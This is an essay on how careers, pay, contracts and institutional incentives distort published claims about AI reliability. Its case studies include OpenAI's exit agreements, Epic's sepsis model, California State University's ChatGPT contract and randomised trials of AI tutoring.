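People who are trying to be accurate can still publish distorted results. Suppose 100 teams each test a new method that is no better than the old one. Ten teams make a programming error that raises the new method's score, and ten make one that lowers it. The teams with low scores suspect an error, search for it and fix it, while the teams with high scores start writing without looking for one. Ten errors then remain in the literature, all in favour of the new method, although every team reported what it found.

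Test results can be misleading even when no one is dishonest. Investors may share only the highest of many honest scores. Test questions can leak into training data by accident, since a developer can hardly read every page of it, and a physicist may use a weak baseline because a colleague recommended it.

Some cases are harder to excuse as ignorance. McGreivy and Hakim found three articles that compared a new method with a strong baseline in the body but with a weaker one in the abstract. The researchers knew the less flattering result and published it, so a careful reader could find it. A company that withholds 26 of 27 scores is hiding results, even if the leaderboard's rules allow it. Training on test questions after promising not to would be dishonest, but an outsider who saw only the final score could not distinguish it from accidental leakage.

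Developers also publish some results that make their models look bad, so they don't always select in their own favour. But competition can reward a distortion that nobody intended. If two equally careful teams submit papers to a conference, and an undetected error adds five points to one team's score, the conference is more likely to accept that team's paper. Other researchers may then copy its method, including the error.

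## How do jobs, pay and careers affect what people say about AI?

Publishing at a leading conference can help a researcher get a job, and many of the best-paid jobs are at companies that sell AI. Other researchers want university posts, and many departments want to hire people who can teach AI. Both groups may have reasons to praise AI, and sometimes to play it down, that have nothing to do with how well it works.

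### Where the jobs and the money are

American universities advertised 588 tenure-track computer science posts for 2026, a third fewer than at the earlier peak, according to *Computer Science Jobs in Academia*, an article by the job board Academic Jobs. Half were in sought-after areas "like AI and security". Another of its articles, *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, puts nearly half in AI-related fields, so the share for AI alone is probably somewhat lower. Academic Jobs benefits from making a field look busy. In *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches*, Wills (2024) counted 865 tenure-track computer science posts two years earlier and also warns that advertisements do not necessarily lead to hires.

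Candidates for academic jobs have fewer posts to compete for. The number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% between 2024 and 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's survey *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. In Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow advises applicants to discuss AI in both their research and teaching statements, because departments will need people to teach new AI degrees. The advice is sensible, but it makes enthusiasm for AI in a job application weak evidence of what the candidate believes.

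In 2022, 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry and 20% went to universities, according to Stanford University's AI Index. In 2011, about 41% went to industry and about the same share to universities.

Pay is one obvious influence on what people say about AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. When Anthropic listed, its employees held an average of $40 million in equity, although early employees presumably held far more than recent recruits. A professor earning $150,000 a year would need over 260 years to earn that much. Some professors also found or advise companies, so they can have a financial stake in those companies while keeping an academic's reputation.

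### Hiring people who already believe

Suppose that of 1,000 graduates, 500 expect AI to become reliable soon and 500 do not. If 300 of the believers and 100 of the doubters take jobs at AI companies, three-quarters of the recruits will be believers, even though nobody has changed their mind. Someone who surveyed the recruits might wrongly conclude that their salaries had changed their views.

There is some evidence that expertise affects who moves to industry. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021) followed researchers' careers and found that those who worked on deep learning, the technique behind most current AI products, were more likely than others to make that move. People usually specialise in a technique because they think it will work, but companies would also want deep-learning experts who doubted it.

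Departures also affect which views are common at a company. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. The opinions of those who remained might look more favourable to the company even if none of them had become more optimistic. But many people who work on AI safety worry about AI because they expect it to become extremely capable, so their departure could leave the remaining staff less cautious on average but no more confident in AI's abilities. The nonprofits that some of them join also select for beliefs, because someone who thinks AI is a passing fad is unlikely to spend years measuring its dangers.

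### Shares, and the hope of a job

Shares give staff a direct interest in their employer's reputation. If an employee owns $40 million of stock and news of a serious fault in the company's main product would lower the price by 2%, publishing that news would cost her $800,000.

The best evidence that a financial stake in an employer keeps people quiet comes from accounting. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that American companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances. Among these companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face allegations from whistle-blowers. These findings are correlations, and they may not apply to AI, because an overoptimistic view of a model is harder to recognise than false accounts. Owning shares can also encourage candour inside a company,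 since employees lose money if customers find a fault before the engineers do.

People may hold back criticism of a company they hope to join. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) tested this with American patent examiners. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. Other inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through. Knowing a future employer's technology well would explain some extra approvals, but not why the approved patents were worse.

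No comparable study of AI researchers seems to exist. Conference organisers could run one, because they know who reviewed each paper and can find out where the reviewers went to work next. They might find a weaker effect than in patents, or even the opposite effect, because AI companies employ people to find faults in their models. A student who publishes a serious weakness in a famous product may improve her chances of a job at the company that makes it.

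### OpenAI's exit agreements

Companies can also restrict criticism by contract. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

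Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. Within days OpenAI removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except those it had also promised not to criticise.

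Such agreements can mislead the public even if everyone who speaks is honest. For example, 100 people might leave a company, half of them thinking its product is unreliable. If 40 of these critics sign, only ten can say so, while the 50 satisfied people can say whatever they like. Five out of six opinions that outsiders could hear would then be favourable. Nobody has published how many people at OpenAI kept quiet because of the agreements, or what they would have said about its models.

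### Disputes over what employees may publish

In December 2020 Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. She had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use, their biases and how easily people mistake fluent text for understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google said it was accepting her resignation immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her.

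Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had reached internal reviewers a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Some colleagues objected that reviewers normally checked for confidential information and did not judge a paper's coverage of the literature. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff and promised a review. The paper appeared in March 2021.

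Google could have had both an honest objection to the paper and a commercial reason to dislike it. Clearer evidence that the company influenced wording came later in December 2020, when Reuters reported that Google had added another review for papers on sensitive topics. A manager had told researchers on one paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone", which they could do without changing any numbers.

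Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* recounts a December 2025 WIRED report that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings on AI's economic effects, such as how many jobs AI might replace. WIRED reported that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left over this. One of them, Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, wrote in a farewell message that the team felt a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

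OpenAI disputed this account. A spokesman told WIRED that the team's analysis covered both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but, as a leading AI company, should also work on solutions. In 2026 OpenAI invited outside economists to apply for its support. The criteria included rigour and fit with the programme's priorities. Outsiders may feel freer than employees to publish bad news, but OpenAI still chooses those priorities.

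A study showing that AI could replace many workers would suggest that it works fairly well. If OpenAI discouraged such a study for fear of a political backlash, the public would have seen less evidence of AI's abilities. The economists' complaint therefore does not imply that OpenAI was exaggerating how reliable its models are. The team's published finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day would attract customers without raising fears of job losses.

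A similar argument broke out in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them had worked on the company's investigation of a hack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The three wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI and making colleagues afraid to speak up.

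OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or the hack, and gave no specific public reasons. Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. But even a justified dismissal could discourage other employees from speaking to outside evaluators, because those employees also do not know which disclosures are allowed.

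### Do company researchers and academics disagree?

In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 American AI experts, roughly six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with roughly four in ten of those at private companies. The experts at companies were partly judging their own employers, so self-interest is an obvious explanation. Loyalty is another, and so is selection, because people who distrust AI companies tend not to work for them.

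Company researchers may also know things that academics do not, because they see how much testing a product gets and often use new models months before the public can. An academic who last tested a model a year ago may be honestly describing a system that few people still use. But academics may have seen AI fail in hospitals and schools that the developers never visit.

The survey also asked about responsible behaviour, which is different from reliability. A person could think that a company's model rarely makes mistakes but that the company is reckless with it. Comparing how well the two groups judge reliability would require asking both to predict one system's results on the same tasks, as in a fair test of MacKenzie's certainty trough.

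A company could separate the effects of knowledge and money on what its employees say about AI better than an outside survey can. Two engineers on the same team may know the same things about a model, while one owns ten times as many shares because she joined three years earlier. If engineers with more shares consistently predicted higher test scores for the model than their colleagues did, and were wrong more often, their shares might be the reason. Those who joined early might also have been more optimistic from the start, so it would help to ask the engineers again after some of them had sold their shares.

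### Scientists who use AI

Scientists outside the AI industry can also benefit from AI's reputation. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, they identified 310,957, or 0.75%, that had used AI.

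Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Those who became project leaders, defined here as the last-named author on a paper, did so in an expected 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 years for other scientists. But as a group, the AI papers covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other papers, apparently because scientists used AI where data were plentiful.

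These differences give a young scientist a good reason to try AI, but they do not show that AI caused the success. Well-funded laboratories can afford both AI specialists and more research of every other kind. Hao and colleagues found that the gaps in papers and citations persisted when they compared scientists with similar early careers. They think AI contributed to the gaps but say they cannot fully identify cause and effect.

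Another problem is that the career analysis counted scientists as AI users if they had published a paper that used AI. If AI papers were scattered at random, a scientist with ten papers would have about a 7% chance of having written at least one, and a scientist with 100 papers would have about a 53% chance. AI users would then be more productive on average even if AI made no difference to their work. Similarly, people who stay in science longer have more time to write an AI paper, so AI users will seem less likely to drop out. An AI paper that a scientist wrote after becoming a project leader also could not have caused the promotion.

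The evidence on promotion is also weaker than the huge sample suggests. Junior scientists who used AI were more likely to become project leaders, but when the team tested each of the six fields separately, the difference was not statistically significant in two of them, even at a lenient threshold of 20% instead of the usual 5%.

The results also cover very different kinds of AI. The most common methods included support vector machines, which became popular in the 1990s, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. Biologists whose careers benefited from these methods have no special reason to say that chatbots are reliable.

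Hao and colleagues measured scientists' success, not their statements about AI. A scientist whose best-known papers depend on an AI method has a motive to defend it, because she would be embarrassed if it proved unreliable. But she may also be the first to notice when it fails. Comparing how often papers that use AI are retracted or corrected with the rate for similar papers that don't would help show whether the rewards go to reliable work.

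### Judging theorists when AI can prove theorems

In theoretical computer science, AI can now prove results that would once have established a young researcher's reputation, which makes it harder to judge job candidates. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Fortnow asks whether departments are now rewarding good prompting and access to expensive models. He thinks judging candidates became difficult earlier, when departments started counting papers and students responded by publishing more and smaller ones. The field lists authors alphabetically, so even before researchers used AI, a hiring committee could not easily tell who had done what.

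A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three later ones, chosen by the candidate. Committees would also question candidates more thoroughly about those works, for instance in a blackboard talk. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts says that assessment by a few selected papers is already common in Europe, and that research funders in Germany and the Netherlands use it. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, but only one or two of the jobs she applied for did.

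Limiting candidates to three papers weakens the incentive to produce many but doesn't remove it. If one in 20 AI-assisted papers is excellent, a candidate who writes ten has a 40% chance of having at least one excellent paper to submit, and a candidate who writes 40 has an 87% chance. Questioning candidates about their papers should help more, because someone who knows little about a proof will struggle to explain why it works. However, a candidate has to study only the three papers she submits.

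Hiring rules can also change what researchers report about AI. If committees give less credit for theorems that AI proved, candidates have a reason to understate AI's part in their work, and anyone who relies on their papers will underestimate what AI can do. Fortnow expects people to word their statements about AI use carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once committees judge candidates by those statements. The same candidates may exaggerate their experience with AI when they apply to teach it.

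The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, faces a similar problem. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee for STOC's 2027 meeting says people can now use AI to solve important problems without understanding them. The 2025 and 2026 meetings each received about 800 submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and many more if it didn't introduce new rules.

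Each author may now appear on at most five submissions. Reviewers can see the authors' names, the papers are public, and at least one author must explain each paper in a 20-to-30-minute video. Authors and reviewers may use language models. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose any substantial use but exempts minor corrections to their own prose.

In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Fortnow worries that the limit will hurt students whose supervisors write many papers, and that judging the videos will hurt non-native English speakers. The second worry is reasonable. The committee says reviewers still evaluate the paper itself, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Fortnow would also require a statement about AI use in every paper, even those written without it. Readers would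 then not have to guess what a missing statement meant.

After the deadline, STOC posted a public list of 1,665 papers, slightly more than the top of the committee's range and about twice the usual number. The rules may have prevented an even larger increase, but one year's count is not enough to tell. The committee may learn more from the videos. If it records how many authors could not explain their own results, other conferences will know whether to copy the requirement.

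## Do research institutions check that AI works before they adopt it?

A university or hospital can usually try an AI product on a few hundred of its own cases before buying it for everyone. But a trial takes staff time, and the people deciding whether to buy may gain little from it. A president who launches an AI programme gets credit when it is announced, while an evaluation comes a year or two later and may embarrass whoever signed the contract. Institutions can also get other early benefits without finding out how often the product makes mistakes. Suppliers cut prices for large customers, funders may prefer applicants who already use AI, companies give researchers credits to spend on their models, and scientists who use AI tend to publish more.

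### Copying under uncertainty

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations unsure what to do copy others that seem successful or respectable. John Meyer and Brian Rowan suggested in 1977 that organisations that adopt a practice for appearances tend to avoid evaluating it, because a bad result would damage their image.

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) found a similar pattern when they studied how American hospitals adopted "total quality management", a fashionable method of improving routine work. Early adopters more often tailored the method to their own problems, while later ones tended to copy the standard version. Copying was associated with a better reputation but not with greater efficiency.

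Copying can also be sensible for each institution and still mislead all of them. Suppose universities decide one after another whether to buy a tutoring program that is equally likely to be useful or useless. Each runs a small trial that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier universities decided but not their results. If the first two buy, the third should buy even if its own trial goes badly, because two good results outweigh one bad one. Every later university is in the same position, so they all buy. Economists call this an informational cascade. If the program is useless, there is a 9% chance that the first two trials are both wrong (0.3²), and about a 16% chance that the universities eventually settle on buying it. A hundred purchases might then depend on two or three trials. If all hundred universities published their trial results instead, the majority would almost never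 be wrong.

### Watson at MD Anderson

In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston hired IBM to build the Oncology Expert Advisor, a program to recommend cancer treatments, starting with leukaemia. It used IBM's Watson system, which had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before. MD Anderson announced the project in October 2013 as part of its "moon shots" campaign against cancer, before anyone could know whether it would help patients.

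The first contract with IBM was worth $2.4 million, and MD Anderson extended it 12 times. Auditors from the University of Texas System, which owns the hospital, reviewed the project in 2016. They found that MD Anderson had paid outside firms about $62 million, including $39 million to IBM and most of the rest to the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers. The project's leaders had bypassed the normal procedures for choosing suppliers and approving new software, and had set some fees just below the amount that required board approval.

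IBM stopped supporting the program in September 2016, before doctors had used it in routine care. By then MD Anderson had moved to a new electronic records system that the program did not work with. IBM said that the research had succeeded and that the hospital could probably have put the program into use.

The auditors said they were not judging the science or whether the program worked, so their report does not contradict IBM. It does show that MD Anderson kept paying for four years without the checks its own rules required. Like MYCIN's developers, but at far greater cost, the hospital learned that good advice is of little use if the program does not fit into doctors' work.

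### Epic's sepsis alarm

Patients are more likely to survive sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, if doctors treat it early. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic medical records to American hospitals, developed a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before independent researchers published a large external validation. Hospitals that already used Epic's records could switch the model on more easily than they could buy one elsewhere. STAT, a health news site, reported in 2021 that Epic had also given hospitals financial incentives, in some cases as much as $1 million, to use features that included its predictive algorithms.

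Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, while Epic had reported 76–83% in its documents. At an alarm threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 33% of the sepsis cases. It raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which doctors had not already given antibiotics in good time.

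Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as customers are supposed to do, and pointed to better results elsewhere. Retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have improved the 63% figure, but changing the threshold would not have, because the figure already covers every possible threshold. A hospital that chooses a lower threshold catches more cases but also gets more false alarms.

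One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so part of its apparent predictive ability came from doctors who already suspected an infection. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found that its ranking was right 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 53% of the time when they counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

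A poor predictor can still be useful if staff respond well to it. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) had the model alert doctors and pharmacists in the emergency department. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital in the following month. The trial had only about 600 patients and added a pharmacist to the response, so the software may not account for all of the improvement. But the trial measured how the alerts affected patients' care and health, which a hospital most needs to know and can't learn from a score of how well the model ranks patients.

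In 2022 Epic released a revised model that relied less on antibiotic orders, and recommended that each hospital train it on its own patients. This was a sensible response to the criticism, but local training makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence of how the model will perform at another, because the two hospitals no longer run quite the same model.

### The study that MIT disowned

For a while, laboratories could cite what looked like excellent evidence that AI would speed up their research. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described an unnamed American company that had given 1,018 scientists, in random order, an AI tool for designing materials. Scientists with the tool had supposedly discovered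 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

Two eminent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper in *The Wall Street Journal*, and other researchers and journalists cited it. Early in 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research questioned it, and Acemoglu and Autor reported the concerns to MIT. In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Citing privacy rules, MIT did not explain what was wrong. The student was no longer at MIT.

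Acemoglu and Autor pointed out that people had discussed the paper extensively although no journal had published it. Its readers could not check the data because they did not know which company it came from. But the enthusiasm for the paper isn't clear evidence of a bias towards AI. The paper also reported that 82% of the scientists had become less satisfied with their work and that most of the gains went to those who were already the best, so pessimists could use it too. Economists usually take a colleague's data on trust, and they might have welcomed an equally neat paper about a new microscope. MIT's announcement removes one reason to believe that AI helps materials scientists, but it doesn't show that AI fails to help them.

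### ChatGPT for half a million people

In February 2025, California State University (CSU) announced that all of its about 470,000 students and 63,000 staff would get ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version of its chatbot for universities. CSU paid $17 million for 18 months and did not invite competing bids, according to NPR's report *This big university system is embracing AI* (Michigan Public, 2026). NPR also obtained a December 2024 planning document in which university leaders called the partnership "a huge branding opp".

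Ed Clark, CSU's chief information officer, gave other reasons in LAist's *Why did the CSU spend millions on ChatGPT amid a budget crisis?* Many students could not afford a $20 monthly subscription, and richer campuses within CSU had begun to make their own deals. Clark also did not want to wait "until we're far behind everybody else". Van Lente found the same fear among the membrane engineers, but wanting poorer students to have the same tools as richer ones is a respectable reason unrelated to competition. Clark also acknowledged to LAist that 80% accuracy was not good enough for many uses.

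In May 2026, CSU renewed the contract for three years at $13 million a year while facing $144 million in budget cuts (Local News Matters, 2026). In its published criteria, CSU put data privacy first, followed by continuity for people already using ChatGPT, price, room to add more users, and opportunities to explore the technology. None of these measures how often the answers are correct or whether students learn more. CSU listed measuring the effect on learning among its next steps, although Clark had said during the first contract that a firm was already developing measures of it. Continuity was a criterion only because of the first contract, since taking a tool away from hundreds of thousands of people is disruptive whether or not it has helped them.

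CSU says it pays $1.60 a month per user, against $8 from the closest competitor. That figure divides the $13 million annual price among 675,000 people, the number CSU expects will eventually have access. But only about 47% of staff and students had activated their accounts by September 2026 (Torres, 2026, *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract*). If that share does not change, CSU will pay about $4.30 a month for each activated account at its present size. This is still cheap, and a low price is a good reason to choose one chatbot over another, but it is a weaker reason to buy any chatbot for people who may not use it.

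CSU did survey people in late 2025 and received 94,060 responses, from fewer than one in five of those it could have reached. Michigan Public reports that about 64% of the students who answered said AI had helped their learning and 35% said it had harmed it, while 65% doubted that it benefited education overall. Of the 84% who used ChatGPT, only about a quarter used the version CSU was paying for. Clark cited the survey as evidence of strong support for AI, and a university advisory committee unanimously recommended the renewal. But the survey had no question about the contract, and students are poor judges of whether a chatbot has helped them learn or only completed their homework.

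CSU could have found out more at little cost by giving 11 of its 22 campuses, chosen at random, access one semester before the others. Students on the remaining campuses would still have used free chatbots, so the comparison would have measured the paid version's advantage over the free one, which is what CSU pays for. Clark would presumably object that half the students would have gone without the paid version for a semester. That is true, but 18 months later CSU would have known whether the delay had put them at a disadvantage.

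Faculty petitioned in January 2026 against renewing the university system's contract with OpenAI, and *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026) reported on student protests in October. The University of California, a separate system, signed its own one-year agreement with OpenAI in November, at a cost of $1.2 million according to *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (Daily Bruin, 2026). The university said that people there already use AI and that access is uneven. Its Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, complained that it had learned of the final decision an hour before the announcement. The one-year term at least gives the university an early chance to stop, if it decides beforehand what result would lead it to stop.

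### A university that tested first

Before offering a chatbot called the Virtual Study Assistant to all 40,000 students, the University of Maryland's provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study it (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The chatbot answers students' questions from materials their instructors choose.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 30 instructors and 2,379 students in autumn 2025. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI tutoring assistant to their courses. Between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with the assistant, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Students in those sections also participated much less in online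 discussions, quizzes and assignments. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

The trial also shows that conflicts of interest don't always decide results. Rice and staff of the division that built the assistant were among the co-authors, and they published an unfavorable result despite having strong reason to hope for a favorable one.

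The estimated drop in grades may be wrong, though. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant harmed only its users, and a similar share used it in the same-course sections, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37/0.15). That would move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, which is hardly believable when many of the users had only one session.

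The fall in grades must have another explanation. Instructors who had the assistant may have taught differently, or their students may have taken it as permission to use other chatbots. Liu and colleagues say that readers should keep the wider AI environment in mind. The result could also be due to chance. The team assigned instructors, not students, so the trial is closer to a comparison of 15 people with 15 others than to one of 2,379 students, and a few harsh graders could change the result a great deal. Grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations across all the courses, and a conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, marks that result as significant only at a lenient 10% threshold. *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think* (2026), by Maryland staff, describes the study as covering more than 40 instructors and 3,000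 students. The difference may have a simple explanation, but if instructors dropped out after the random assignment, the two groups may no longer have been alike.

The University of Maryland kept the AI assistant. Its *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* tells instructors to use the tool as a supplement to course materials and office hours, and argues that giving students access is not in itself a way of teaching them. The students' behaviour supports this. They asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of their requests, and for feedback on their own work in under 1%. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it. Maryland could test whether the new advice helps by giving it to a random half of instructors first.

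Another trial suggests that how instructors set up AI matters. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes, and measured learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams. Students in the AI classes improved by 0.32 standard deviations more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The two trials are compatible, because an instructor who designs a tool is likely to build lessons around it, while most of Maryland's instructors switched one on and left the settings alone. Neither trial tested ChatGPT Edu, so CSU's supporters and critics should cite both trials with care.

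### The campaign against adoption

Some academics want universities to refuse AI products. In *Open Letter* (2025), 31 academics, mostly at Dutch universities and led by the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, called on Dutch universities to keep AI out of their software, ban it for student assignments and stop normalising hype. They also asked universities to reconsider their financial ties with AI companies and to protect staff who decline to use AI. They argue that language models produce text without regard to truth, so even their correct output is right by accident, and that using them weakens students' ability to think. Guest and 17 co-authors developed the case in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia* (2026), which compares universities' acceptance of AI companies with their past acceptance of the tobacco and oil industries.

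Part of this case does not depend on reliability. A university might reasonably refuse a perfectly accurate chatbot because it does not want a company to have its data, or because it thinks students should struggle with their own essays. Other parts can be tested. The letter calls AI models "useless to us", which was an overstatement in 2025 and is harder to defend now that AI can prove important theorems. Some evidence suggests that AI hinders learning, but tools designed by instructors had the opposite effect in the trial at 19 universities.

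The letter's title attacks "uncritical" adoption of AI, and its signatories have a good argument against CSU on that point. But universities that banned AI in assignments would also be adopting a policy before measuring its effects. Teachers would have to enforce the ban, probably by making unreliable guesses about who had cheated. A department could test the ban by forbidding AI in one section of a course, permitting it in another, and giving both the same supervised exam.

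### What waiting costs

In *Universities are failing this AI moment* (2026), the biologist Ran Blekhman argues that universities are too slow to respond to AI. He notes that an MIT committee took eight months to write its report on AI in teaching and research, while the models changed every few weeks. Meanwhile, laboratories and instructors make up their own rules. The University of Chicago, where he works, gave everyone free access to Anthropic's Claude, but its social sciences division banned AI from its core courses. At CSU, 40% of faculty forbid or discourage AI in class, although the university is paying for it. Students are not waiting for a decision either, and in a British survey he cites, 95% of undergraduates used AI in some form.

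A university that postpones a purchase until it has evidence therefore leaves its students using free chatbots, with weaker privacy and whatever rules each teacher makes up. But Blekhman's remedy is for institutions to issue guidance quickly, which they can do without buying anything. His argument is a better case for quickly deciding how people should use AI than for signing a three-year contract.

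A laboratory's own tests of AI can also miss harm to science as a whole. A laboratory that timed its work before and after buying an AI system would see any gain in speed, but not the narrowing of topics that Hao and colleagues found across the sciences. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of medical papers that found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. Such errors are still rare, and the rise probably reflects wider use of AI rather than worse models. But anyone can check in under a minute that a reference exists, so some researchers are evidently not doing even that.

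The paper grew out of a debate among researchers, mostly economists, on whether AI's benefits to science outweigh its risks and whether academia's existing rules can manage those risks. The vote shifted from 10–6 in favour to 9–8. Those who changed their minds accepted the benefits but no longer thought the rules were sufficient.

Testing also has to keep up with the product. Maryland's assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The trial took place in autumn 2025, and the results came out in October 2026, when several newer generations of models were out. If a university waits for a perfect study, it may no longer be able to buy the product tested by the time the results arrive. It would do better to run a small trial every semester with the same exam, and to sign contracts that end soon after the results come in.

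## Can incentives also lead people to understate AI's reliability?

A university or hospital may get its second opinion on an AI product from people who would lose out if the product succeeded. The campaigners against AI in Dutch universities have teaching methods and reputations to protect, just as CSU's managers have a contract to defend. Professions that compete with AI, critics with an audience, and safety organisations whose donors worry about AI also have reasons to rate it poorly or raise alarm about it.

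A low assessment is different from an alarming one. A translator who wants to keep her clients will say AI makes too many mistakes. A campaigner seeking donations may say AI could soon help design a biological weapon, which assumes it can do very difficult work. Alarm therefore tends to raise estimates of AI's capability, even if the campaigner also thinks nobody can rely on it to follow instructions.

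### Professions that compete with AI

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists had an obvious motive to object, but they were right about the jobs. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Radiologists also knew, as Hinton apparently did not, how much of their work doesn't involve reading scans.

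*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Agarwal and colleagues, provides better evidence that professionals can underrate AI. In the experiment, radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI program's estimates. The program alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average, partly because they gave the estimates too little weight. The experiment demonstrates this bias but doesn't show that self-interest caused it. The radiologists were reading old cases for researchers, so ignoring the program did nothing to protect their jobs. They may just have trusted their own judgment too much.

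### Critics who believe the advertising

Vinsel (2021), a professor at Virginia Tech, argued in *You're Doing It Wrong* that critics of technology can spread the hype they mean to attack, which he calls "criti-hype". The critic accepts a company's boast about what its product can do but presents it as frightening. For example, people who warn that social media can control minds are repeating what the platforms tell advertisers. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw relays the writer Cory Doctorow's related point that overblown claims about Meta's power to make people buy things attract investors.

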